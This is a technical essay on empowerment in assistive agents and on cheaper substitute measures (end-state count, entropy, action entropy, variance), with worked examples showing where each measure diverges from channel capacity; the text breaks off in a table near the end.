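# Reachable goals and the spread of end states as substitutes for empowerment in assistive agents

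## What empowerment measures and why assistants use cheaper substitutes

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent, human or artificial, could influence its surroundings over the next few steps. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents that have no particular task. Other researchers later applied it to assistants, such as a household robot or a program that shares the controls of a vehicle, which can act to raise the empowerment of the person they serve. Empowerment takes so long to compute exactly that these assistants often train on measures that are quicker to compute but do not always rank situations as empowerment would.

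### Helping a person whose goal is unknown

An assistant usually can't observe what a person wants, so a common approach is to infer it from their actions. In goal inference, the assistant starts with a probability for each candidate goal, then raises the probability of the goals that would make the person's actions sensible. Suppose a person is equally likely to be heading for room B or room C. People heading for B step right 60% of the time, and people heading for C step right 40% of the time. If the person steps right once, the probability of B rises from 50% to 60%. An assistant that acts on its best guess would now open the door to B, which would be the wrong door 40% of the time.

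More observation would usually settle that case, but it may not fix two failures that Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"). First, the 60% and 40% come from a model of how people act, typically the assumption that they choose well most of the time and err at random, and real people may not act that way. Second, the true goal may be missing from the list of candidates, in which case its probability is zero and no evidence can raise it.

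Their alternative is to widen what the person can bring about, without inferring a goal. They illustrate it with a robot that operates four doors around a person who wants to get to C. A robot that infers the wrong goal opens only B, and the person can't reach C. A robot that tries to increase the person's options opens B and C. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person to pass through and D leads to the same place as C. The same reasoning roughly indicates what role the robot should take when heavy objects block a hallway. It could clear a path or carry the person to the far end, and a robot that tries to increase the person's options clears the path.

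In Du and colleagues' own grid simulations, goal inference was the quicker form of help whenever the list of candidate goals was short and included the true one. Researchers are still developing goal-based assistance. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes that an AI system keep a structured record of a person's goals, retrieve the parts relevant to a request, and revise them as new information comes up. The goal-free approach has also spread beyond robots. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a language-model assistant that learns to write the predictable parts of a person's text or code, without trying to infer what they are building, so that they can spend their effort on design decisions.

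### From entropy to empowerment

Measuring a person's options as a number requires a few definitions. A state describes the situation at one moment, an action is a move open to the person, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon is the number of steps to look ahead. A rollout is one simulated run from a given state up to the horizon, and its end state is the state in which it finishes.

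Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome, in bits:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

Four equally likely end states have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain end state has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows which actions the person took:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

The subtraction removes variation that doesn't depend on the actions taken. If the wind blows a boat about at random, the end states vary a good deal, but knowing what the helmsman did doesn't reduce that variation. The two terms are equal, so the helmsman's empowerment is zero.

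Mutual information still depends on how often the person takes each action. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, removed that dependence by borrowing an idea from telecommunications. They treated a sequence of actions as a signal, the world as a noisy channel, and what the agent senses afterwards as the message received. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of this one. With the state in place of the sensor reading, as Du and colleagues have it, the empowerment of a state $s$ over a horizon of $T$ steps is

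$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

*Empowerment* (2005), a companion paper by Klyubin and colleagues, explains that counting the available actions is not enough, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. Capacity accounts for both. Where there is no randomness, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, Klyubin and colleagues found that capacity is $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$ after $n$ steps. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives a capacity of 5.93 bits.

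The doors work the same way. Count the spot where the person stands as one possible end state. With every door shut, empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Opening B makes it 1 bit, and opening B and C makes it $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Opening A and D as well leaves it at 1.58. (This assumes that doors always work. If C sometimes jammed, a second way into the same room would make the person's control more reliable, and capacity could rise.)

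Empowerment also depends on which variables the state includes. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on their grid. When the agent's sensor registered the box's position, five-step empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits near the box, because routes that ended in the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the sensor did not register the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. An assistant's designer therefore determines which kinds of influence count toward empowerment by choosing the state variables.

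### A capacity worked by hand

Noise lowers the figure. Take a person with two buttons, left and right, and two outcomes, also left and right. Each button gives the matching outcome 90% of the time and the other outcome 10% of the time. Whichever button the person presses, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome is

$$h(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

This term does not depend on how often the person presses each button, so the maximum occurs when the entropy of the outcome is largest. If the person presses each button half the time, both outcomes are equally likely and the entropy reaches its largest value, 1 bit. Empowerment is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. By this measure, a 10% error rate removes almost half of the person's influence.

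Now suppose the person presses left 90% of the time. The outcome is then left 82% of the time, its entropy is about 0.68 bits, and the mutual information is $0.68 - 0.47 = 0.21$ bits. This figure is effective empowerment, which is computed under the person's actual or modelled behaviour with no maximisation. It is lower than empowerment, although the buttons are the same, because it measures how much the outcome reflects the person's actual choices rather than what the person could do with the buttons.

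Assuming an even spread over the actions saves a lot of work by skipping the maximisation, but it can greatly underestimate empowerment. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) imagined an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent has two options, worth 1 bit, but under an even spread the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the last action is chosen only 1% of the time. Longer horizons make this worse. In a small world with two actions and a trap from which no action escapes, they found a state whose capacity stayed at 1 bit from one step to five, while the mutual information under an even spread fell from 1 bit to about 0.2 because so many of the 32 five-step sequences ended in the trap.

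### Fixed sequences and acting with feedback

The maximum in the definition runs over whole sequences of actions chosen in advance, which is the open-loop form. People mostly act in the closed-loop form, adjusting to what has happened. The two forms can give very different values. For example, suppose a joystick's left and right swap at random, and a light shows the current wiring before each push. A push planned in advance is equally likely to land on either side, so it carries 0 bits about the final position. A person who checks the light can pick the side every time, which gives 1 bit.

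Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, guessed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation, and most of the work they surveyed was open-loop. For assistance, the closed-loop form seems more natural, since the person is watching. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, adopt it for that reason and measure influence over the whole path of states, not only the end state. Their version is always at least as large as the open-loop one, because the behaviours it maximises over include fixed sequences. They also warn that, in either form, the behaviour that achieves the maximum serves only to score the state and does not predict what the person will do.

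### The price of an exact answer

The standard way to find the maximum in a noisy world is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It needs to know, for every action sequence, the probability of each end state. It starts by giving all sequences the same probability and then repeats a short cycle:

1. Average the end-state distributions of all the sequences, weighted by their current probabilities.
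2. For each sequence, compute how far its own end-state distribution diverges from that average, in bits.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 raised to the power of its divergence.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and stop once the estimate of capacity hardly changes.

This moves probability towards sequences with distinctive results. In the example with 100 actions, the average distribution at the start puts 99% on the common state and 1% on the rare one. The update multiplies the probability of each of the 99 equivalent actions by about 1.01, and that of the odd one by 100. After rescaling, the odd action has probability one half and the other 99 share the rest, which is the optimal split. One pass is enough here, though most problems need many.

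Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many action sequences. A person with 6 actions and a horizon of 10 steps has $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ of them, and the algorithm needs an end-state distribution for each one to score a single state. In a world without randomness, a program can instead find the reachable states directly by spreading outwards one step at a time. Ten steps on the open grid give nearly 10 million sequences but only 221 reachable cells. This method doesn't work when there is randomness, because each sequence then has its own distribution of end states and counts as a separate input to the channel.

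In continuous worlds, the algorithm must also estimate the divergences from random samples. Jung and colleagues reported that the work per cycle then grows with the square of the number of sequences, multiplied by the number of samples. Their most demanding experiment, a simulated gymnast on a high bar, used 243 sequences and 200 samples, or roughly 12 million terms per cycle. With 60 million sequences and the same number of samples, each cycle would require about $7 \times 10^{17}$ terms. Jung and colleagues limited the number of sequences by holding each action fixed for several simulation steps. For a simulated bicycle, this let 125 sequences cover 12 steps, while free choice at every step would have produced 244 million sequences. However, this method ignores whatever the rider could achieve by changing actions during the steps when one is held fixed.

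Training an assistant means repeating this computation many times. AvE adds a multiple of the person's estimated empowerment to the assistant's reward at each state, so every state visited in training needs a score. Its main test was a game in which a player and a program together land a spacecraft using six actions. Training runs with simulated players lasted 500 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or as many as 500,000 states. At a horizon of 10 steps, even one rollout per action sequence would require about 30 trillion rollouts.

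Variational and Gaussian-channel methods are faster approximations. Variational methods train a neural network to infer the agent's actions from the starting and end states, and more accurate guesses give a higher lower bound on empowerment. Gaussian-channel methods treat the end state as a linear function of the actions plus normally distributed noise. They split that function into independent channels and divide a fixed amount of action strength among them using the standard water-filling rule. Salge and colleagues recommended the Gaussian method for its speed, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses it.

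Du and colleagues judged all of these methods too computationally demanding for reinforcement learning, especially when the program has to learn while a person plays. That judgement is hard to dispute for Blahut–Arimoto and its sampled version. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) had already called that approach unsuitable for robots that must compute as they act, and proposed a replacement. I think the problem with the Gaussian method is more its fit to the task than its speed. It needs a nearly linear model of the dynamics, which is a poor match for a lander that has on-off thrusters and can crash into a surface.

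Two families of substitute avoid the calculation. One measures spread, running some rollouts from a state and checking how varied their end states are, without modeling the channel from actions to end states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated empowerment in worlds without randomness from a sparse sample of action sequences. Du and colleagues adapted that idea to continuous space by taking the variance of the end states over just ten rollouts, because almost every rollout there ends in a different state and counting distinct end states means little.

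Measures of goal reachability start with a list of goals a person might have. They take the probability that the person would reach each goal if they pursued it, and combine these probabilities into one score. This doesn't require guessing which goal the person actually has. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) assumes a robot that neither knows people's actual goals nor forms beliefs about them. The main appeal of these measures is what they capture, rather than their speed. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals. On this view, a reachability score that differs from empowerment may be correcting it.

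## Measuring the spread of states a person can end up in

A spread measure summarises, in a single number, where a person could end up from a given state. The calculation has four steps, and the designer has a decision to make at each:

1. Choose the state variables that count. The lander in Du and colleagues' game has a position, a velocity, a tilt, a rate of turn and sensors for touching the ground, but AvE's measure uses only its final position.
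2. Choose how the simulated person acts. The simplest option is to pick actions at random. The alternative is a model of how the person usually behaves.
3. Run rollouts from the state to the horizon and keep the end states.
4. Reduce the end states to one number.

Four measures are in use. AvE uses the variance of the end states. The other three come from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), in which a helper learns to widen the choices of another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wants. The three measures are the number of end states, the entropy of the end states, and the entropy of the leader's next action.

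The first two of these, like AvE's variance, don't require any record of which actions led to which end state. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, note that this makes Franzmeyer and colleagues' approach simpler to compute than empowerment. (It also means that random disturbances can pass for choice.)

### Counting end states

The end-state count is the number of states that the person has any chance of being in at the horizon $T$:

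$$N_T(s) = \left|\{\,s' : P(S_T = s' \mid s) > 0\,\}\right|$$

The base-2 logarithm of this count expresses it in bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the count "discrete choice". They compute the probabilities under the leader's own policy, so in principle a room that the leader never enters would not count. However, they assume that the leader favours better actions but never rules any out, so the count covers every state the leader can reach.

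The usual way to count end states is sparse sampling, which AvE adapted from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. The agent in that paper acted in a small, Minecraft-like world of blocks, with 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, which gives about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ sequences. Before each move, the program ran 1,000 random sequences from every state the agent could move to, counted the distinct locations where they ended, and took the logarithm of that count. Du and colleagues used the same method in their grid simulations, with 1,000 trajectories, but counted distinct arrangements of the person and the blocks.

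When the world has no randomness, a single visit to a state proves that the person can reach it reliably, because repeating the same actions would lead there again. Otherwise, the visit might have been luck.

A sample can miss states but can't invent them, so the estimate is always too low or exactly right. If a random sequence ends in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, then $m$ sequences find, on average,

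$$|S| - \sum_s \bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)^m$$

of the $|S|$ reachable states. Take ten reachable states, for a true value of 3.32 bits. If all ten are equally likely, 50 sequences find 9.9 of them on average, and the estimate is almost perfect. If one state has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 50 sequences find only about 4.6, and the estimate falls to roughly 2.2 bits. The paper describes the formula as an approximation because it ignores the fact that one sequence can't discover two states. In fact averages add up whether or not the events are independent, so the formula is exact for independent samples. The approximation comes in with the logarithm, since the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms.

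The paper treats this bias as partly an advantage. The agent favours states that many sequences lead to, because they are the easiest to find, and these states are more likely to stay reachable if one route closes. The paper also notes that the agent may fail to register the loss of a state that only a few sequences reach. This is more serious for an assistant, because it could block the place a person is already heading for, with almost no effect on its score, if getting there takes a long and exact route.

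Counts also include places with no way back. One version of the block-world agent could dig down but couldn't climb back up. It usually stayed on the surface, but its score there included the positions it could have dug down to. Similarly, a ledge that a person can drop onto but never leave adds as much to their count as an ordinary room. The paper mentions a stricter variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states the agent could get back from.

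### Entropy of the end states

End-state entropy is the entropy of the end-state distribution, $H_T(s) = H(S_T \mid s)$, so it accounts for how likely each end state is.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call this "entropic choice". It is at most the logarithm of the number of end states, and it equals that logarithm only when all the end states are equally likely. In the uneven example above, with one state at 91% and nine at 1% each, the logarithm is 3.32 bits but the entropy is 0.72 bits.

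This makes entropy much less sensitive to a stray observation. Suppose a faulty sensor once records the person in a room they can't get into. The count goes up by one, while the entropy barely changes. But entropy is low for a person who has many options and nearly always picks the same one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching the leader, without a simulator for testing what the leader might do. Their helper records how often the leader moves from each state to each other state in a transition matrix. Multiplying the starting state by this matrix once per step gives the probability of every end state. The number of non-zero probabilities is the number of end states the leader can reach, and the entropy is calculated from the same probabilities.

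One of their tests had a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. A smaller version shows the arithmetic. Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, with the door between B and C. A person in A stays put half the time and moves to B half the time. A person in B stays put half the time and tries each neighbouring cell a quarter of the time. Starting from A, the probabilities after two steps are:

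| | A | B | C | Count | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper on the switch | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 3 (1.58 bits) | 1.41 bits |
| Helper off the switch | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2 (1 bit) | 0.95 bits |

Standing on the switch raises both measures. Entropy rises less, by 0.45 bits against 0.58, because the person seldom reaches C in two steps.

The calculation needs a separate matrix for each position of the helper, and it assumes that the helper stays where it is up to the horizon. It treats the helper separately because the state of the whole system includes the helper's position, so a helper that maximised the entropy of that state could do so just by moving around. If a robot wanders at random among four rooms while the person is locked in a fifth, the combined state has 2 bits of entropy, all of it from the robot's position. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measure the entropy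 that remains once the helper's actions are known, $H(S_T \mid A_{\text{helper}}, s)$, which is zero in this example.

### Entropy of the next action

The cheapest of the four measures looks one step ahead and assumes that no two actions lead to the same state. The entropy of the next state is then the same as the entropy of the person's next action:

$$H_1(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

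Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this measure "immediate choice". It requires only the person's policy, not a simulator or transition matrix, and a neural network can learn to predict that policy from observed behaviour.

The assumption fails wherever actions have no effect or duplicate one another. Suppose a person in the corner of a grid can step in four directions or stay put, and picks among the five actions at random. The action entropy is 2.32 bits, the same as in open space. If walking into a wall leaves the person where they are, three of the five actions have the same result, and the entropy of the next state is only 1.37 bits. A designer who uses the raw policy in the formula would therefore fail to account for the walls, unless the person has learned not to walk into them.

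The measure worked better in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments than this might suggest. In a foraging game, the leader could collect an apple only if a partner stood on another side of it. The leader's action entropy averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a partner acting at random. A helper trained to raise this entropy earned the leader about as much as a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the runner's action entropy protected the runner from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the runner's reward. The researchers suggest this was because the entropy gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the reward mostly gave them feedback only when the runner was caught.

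These experiments computed the entropy directly from the leader's policy, so they don't show how well the method works when the helper has to estimate that policy by watching the leader. Another problem is that action entropy is low when people know what they want, even if they have many options. Someone with ten open doors who walks straight to the fourth has an action entropy near zero. An assistant that maximised this entropy could raise it by making the fourth door no better than the others.

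### Variance of the end states

For a single coordinate $x$, such as a position along a corridor, the end-state variance over $N$ rollouts is

$$V_T(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i - \bar{x}\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the value at the end of rollout $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average. AvE's procedure, which Du and colleagues call an "empowerment-inspired diversity bonus", starts every rollout from the state it is scoring, picks random actions up to the horizon, stores the final state, and returns one variance for the whole collection. It uses a simulator to run the rollouts, which Franzmeyer and colleagues count against it, since an assistant in the real world may not have one.

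The procedure leaves a question open when a state has more than one coordinate. The pseudocode takes the variance of the "flattened" end states. Flattening normally means stringing all the numbers together into one list, so that horizontal positions and heights go into the same average. With $d$ coordinates, the variance of such a list is

$$V_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} V_j \;+\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x}\right)^2$$

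where $V_j$ and $\bar{x}_j$ are the variance and average of coordinate $j$, and $\bar{x}$ is now the average of the whole list. The first term is the spread of the end states. The second is the difference between the coordinates' averages, and it has nothing to do with spread.

Suppose ten rollouts all end at horizontal position 0 and height 10. These identical end states have zero spread, but flattening their coordinates into one list gives ten zeros and ten tens, with a variance of 25. At height 20, the variance would be 100. A bonus computed this way would reward an assistant for lifting the craft, whether or not the pilot gained any control.

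Du and colleagues may have meant a different calculation, because they also describe the bonus as the variance in the lander's final positions. That description would fit a calculation that sums the variances of the individual coordinates. The released code keeps the two AvE experiments in separate directories, and anyone who reuses it should check which variance each one computes. For a new implementation, the sum of the coordinate variances is the safer choice because it is zero when all the end states coincide.

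### How far the measures disagree

Two people are on a line of numbered cells. The first is equally likely to end up in any of the five cells from 0 to 4. The second is equally likely to end up in cell 0 or cell 10. For the action entropy, we assume that a different action leads to each cell.

| Measure | What it needs | Cells 0 to 4 | Cells 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state count | A simulator or observed transitions | 5 | 2 |
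| End-state entropy | A simulator or observed transitions | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Next-action entropy | The person's policy | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| End-state variance | A simulator, as AvE uses it | 2 | 25 |

The first person has more choice by the first three measures, but the second has far more by variance. An assistant trained to maximize variance would give up three of the first person's five options to move the remaining two far enough apart. That might be right if nearby cells are practically the same place, like two spots on a sofa, but it would be wrong if the cells are the five buttons of a lift, which lead to different floors.

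In the published experiments, replacing the count with entropy made almost no difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that both measures led to the same behaviour at every setting they tried in their grid worlds. They also built a test with no spatial layout, in which a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers whose preferences it didn't know. When the helper distributed resources at random, about 34% of the consumers' attempts to use one failed. With either measure, between 7% and 8% failed, about the same as with a helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences.

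Replacing the count with variance had a larger effect. In Du and colleagues' grid simulations, an assistant moved heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. When the person was trapped in a corner, the count-based assistant succeeded in every trial, and the person took 5.24 steps on average to reach the goal. With variance, the success rate was 99% and the average rose to 8.79 steps. When the person was trapped in the centre, both assistants succeeded every time, but the average rose from 4.8 steps to 6.71 with variance. Du and colleagues attributed the occasional failure to variance being an inaccurate measure of empowerment, which sometimes led the assistant to put a block on the goal. The simulations used a small grid with 100 trials in each condition, so they don't indicate how large the difference would be elsewhere.

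### Units and the choice of variables

Variance depends on units. If the two cells in the example are 10 metres apart, the variance is 25 square metres, or 250,000 square centimetres. With a single variable, changing the units multiplies every state's score by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The choice of units still affects training, because the assistant's reward includes the variance multiplied by a fixed weight. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 in the lander game and found that 0.001 worked best, but that figure applies only to the game's units.

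When the score adds up variables of different kinds, the units can change the ranking too. Suppose a designer adds tilt to a craft's position and has to score two states:

| | Variance of position | Standard deviation of tilt | Total, tilt in degrees | Total, tilt in radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4 m² | 10° | 104 | 4.03 |
| State 2 | 9 m² | 5° | 34 | 9.01 |

In degrees, state 1 scores three times as high as state 2, but in radians it scores less than half as high. A common remedy is to divide each variable by a reference range, such as the width of the screen for position and a half-turn for tilt. The range has to be the same for every state, because dividing by the spread of each state's own rollouts would give every state a variance of 1 and erase the differences between them.

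Counts and entropies of separate boxes don't depend on units, but they do depend on how finely the designer divides the space. In a continuous space, a count is useful only if the boxes are a sensible size. Suppose we compare two states using ten rollouts from each. A person can end up anywhere within a 1-metre stretch of a corridor from the first state and within an 8-metre stretch from the second. Boxes 1 metre long separate the two states clearly. With boxes a tenth of a millimetre long, the ten rollouts from either state would nearly always end in ten different boxes, and with boxes 50 metres long they would usually all end in one.

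The continuous version of entropy uses the density of the end states, so it doesn't need boxes. Changing the units adds the same number of bits to every state's score, for example $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ per coordinate when going from metres to centimetres. The ranking of states therefore stays the same, even when the variables have different units, whereas changing units can change a ranking based on a sum of variances. But estimating a density takes many more rollouts than estimating a variance.

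The choice of variables affects empowerment too, as the pushable box showed, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in agents trained to maximise it. Spread measures have the additional weakness of responding to variables the person can't affect. Adding a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green to the five-cell example doubles the count to 10 and raises the entropy to 3.32 bits, but leaves empowerment unchanged. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes this point geometrically. When actions affect only one feature of the world, the value of the other feature doesn't change which actions count as the most distinct under empowerment.

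An extra bit does no harm if it appears in every state, because the ranking doesn't change. It matters when the variable varies more in some places than in others. If the state includes passing cars, an assistant could raise a person's score by taking them to a busy junction. Leaving such variables out guards against this and doesn't change the person's empowerment. Redundant variables can also distort the total. Listing a craft's position twice, once for each landing leg, doubles the position's contribution to a summed variance but doesn't change the entropy. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked how the choice of state variables affects AvE's variance, and the published version leaves a rigorous study of the measure's properties to later work.

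### How many rollouts are enough

A sample of ten end states contains at most ten different ones, so neither the entropy of the sample nor the base-2 logarithm of the count can exceed $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. This limit is the same whether the person could reach 15 places or 15,000. More rollouts raise it, but each extra bit requires at least twice as many.

Random behaviour sets a second limit, which extra rollouts don't remove in practice. Suppose a person on a long line of cells takes 100 steps, each to the left or to the right. They can end in 101 places, which gives them an empowerment of 6.66 bits. They could reach the rightmost of these by stepping right every time, but a simulated person who chooses each step by tossing a coin would get there about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. About 96% of such random walks end within 20 cells of the start, and the entropy of the end states is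 only about 4.37 bits.

| Random walk of 100 steps | Distinct end states | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the person could reach | 101 | 6.66 |
| Found by 1,000 rollouts, on average | about 31 | 4.95 |
| Found by 10 rollouts, on average | about 8 | 3 |

With more rollouts, an entropy estimate would converge to 4.37 bits, the correct entropy for that behaviour. The count would reach 101, but only after more rollouts than anyone could run. An assistant that put a wall 60 cells from the start would therefore barely change either score, even though it would remove 20 of the places the person could choose to go, or 40 with a wall on each side.

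Variance has no ceiling of this kind, which is part of its appeal when rollouts are scarce. The variance of the random walk is 100, and ten rollouts will give that figure on average if the formula divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$. But any one estimate is unreliable. For end states that follow a bell curve, as these nearly do, the typical error is a fraction $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$ of the true value, or 47% with ten rollouts. Two states whose variances differ by a fifth would often be ranked in the wrong order. An assistant can still learn from a signal this noisy because training averages over many states, but a designer comparing two particular states would need far more rollouts. A thousand would reduce the typical error to about 4.5%.

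## When the spread of end states matches channel capacity

More rollouts make the estimate of a spread measure more accurate, but the measure itself can still differ from empowerment. Empowerment is the largest possible value of $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, where $H(S)$ is the overall uncertainty about the end state and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known. Spread measures capture something like $H(S)$ and leave out $H(S \mid A)$.

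### Worlds without randomness

When every action sequence leads to exactly one end state, $H(S \mid A)$ is zero. Empowerment is then the largest end-state entropy that the person could produce. As Salge and colleagues point out, entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. The person can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences at random. Empowerment is therefore

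$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \log_2 N_T(s)$$

and the end-state count ranks states exactly as empowerment does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* limits its sampling method to discrete worlds without randomness for this reason.

The logarithm still matters in training, because an assistant adds up scores over time. Suppose it can give a person four reachable states at each of two moments, or one at the first and nine at the second. Adding the counts favors the uneven plan, 10 to 8. Adding their base-2 logarithms favors the steady plan, with 4 bits against 3.17. Franzmeyer and colleagues add up the counts, whereas Du and colleagues took the logarithm in their grid simulations.

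End-state entropy under a fixed behaviour equals effective empowerment in a world without randomness. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes empowerment as the largest effective empowerment achievable from a state, so the entropy can't exceed it. However, the entropy can fall short by different amounts in different states, so it can rank two states in the opposite order to empowerment. Suppose a person has 32 equally likely action sequences in both the kitchen and the hall. From the kitchen, 16 sequences lead to one place and 16 to another, so entropy and empowerment are both 1 bit. From the hall, 30 sequences lead to one place, and the other two each lead to a different place. Empowerment is higher in the hall, at 1.58 bits, but entropy is lower, at 0.40 bits.

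One small grid showed no obvious sign of this problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues had a leader move at random for three steps, mapped the number of reachable states and the entropy of the end states for each cell, and found the two maps qualitatively similar. Only the leader's choices were random, so the logarithm of the number of reachable states was exactly the channel capacity. Their comparison therefore also tested entropy against capacity, although only by eye.

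Variance can rank two situations in the opposite order from empowerment even when the person controls the outcome completely, as in the earlier comparison of cells 0 to 4 with cells 0 and 10. The two measures give the same ranking if the end states are always $k$ equally likely cells in an unbroken row, because the variance is then $(k^2-1)/12$, which grows with $k$ as empowerment does.

These results apply to influence over the end state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that when empowerment covers the whole path, capacity in a world without randomness is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. On an open grid with five actions, a person can reach 13 cells in two steps (3.70 bits) but can take 25 different paths (4.64 bits), so counting end states would understate this version of empowerment.

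### Randomness the person can't control

Suppose a person in state C is on ice. Whatever they do, they are equally likely to slide to any of eight neighbouring cells in a row. In state D they are on dry ground and choose at random among four actions, each of which reliably leads to a different cell in a row of four.

| | State C (ice) | State D (dry ground) |
|---|---|---|
| End-state count | 8 | 4 |
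| End-state entropy | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| End-state variance | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Uncertainty left once the actions are known | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits |

All three spread measures are higher on the ice, where the person has no influence. An assistant that maximised any of them would push the person onto the ice. If the person chose among the same four actions in both states, the entropy of the next action would be 2 bits in each, so it wouldn't distinguish the two states.

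The geometry in Ji and colleagues' paper explains this failure. Each way of behaving produces a probability distribution over later states, and empowerment corresponds to the radius of the set of distributions the person can bring about. On the ice, every action produces the same distribution, so the set is a single point with radius zero. Spread measures depend on how wide the average distribution is, not on how far apart the distributions from different actions are.

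A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave a more realistic case, asking what a wheelchair would do if it used AvE's variance to empower its occupant. Someone who uses a pedestrian crossing will almost certainly reach the other side of the road, while someone who jaywalks could end up in many different situations. If this wider range of outcomes shows up in the occupant's final position, the wheelchair would score higher by jaywalking. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that noise which varies between states affects the measure.

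### Equal noise and a strong signal

Du and colleagues say their use of variance assumes homogeneous noise and a high signal-to-noise ratio. Noise is homogeneous if it adds the same uncertainty in every state. $H(S \mid A)$ is then constant, so leaving it out raises every state's entropy score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

In continuous worlds, empowerment needs some noise to be useful. Without noise, the capacity is generally infinite, because a position measured with unlimited precision could carry unlimited information. In a simulation with a finite list of action sequences, Salge and colleagues note, nearly every sequence ends in a slightly different place, so every state gets the same score, the logarithm of the number of sequences. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* therefore runs its simulations with a little normally distributed noise, which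 can represent the limited precision of actions or sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the sensors for the same purpose.

According to *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026), maximising capacity is equivalent to maximising the entropy of the end state if the added noise is small and doesn't depend on the state. The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the reachable region's volume, so volume is the continuous counterpart of the end-state count. Daubt and Redder estimate the volume by drawing a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around sampled end points and subtracting the areas where runs ended in a collision. The hull still includes other gaps, so two distant clusters of end points would score as highly as end points spread across the whole stretch between them. In simulated drone flights, including this measure in the reward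 raised the success rate from 82% to as much as 99%. This shows that the volume is a useful training signal for a drone protecting its own options, but it doesn't test how well the volume matches a separately computed capacity.

The Gaussian channel makes the two assumptions about variance easier to examine. Suppose a person's final position is the sum of a signal, which depends on their actions, and normally distributed noise. If the signal can have a variance of at most $P$ and the noise has a variance of $N$, the final position has a variance of up to $P + N$, and the capacity in bits is

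$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

When $N$ is the same everywhere, a higher total variance always means a higher capacity. When $N$ differs, the ranking can reverse. Take a boat that responds equally well to its helmsman in two places, one calm and one with strong gusts:

| | Signal variance | Noise variance | Total variance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 15 | 1 | 16 | 2 bits |
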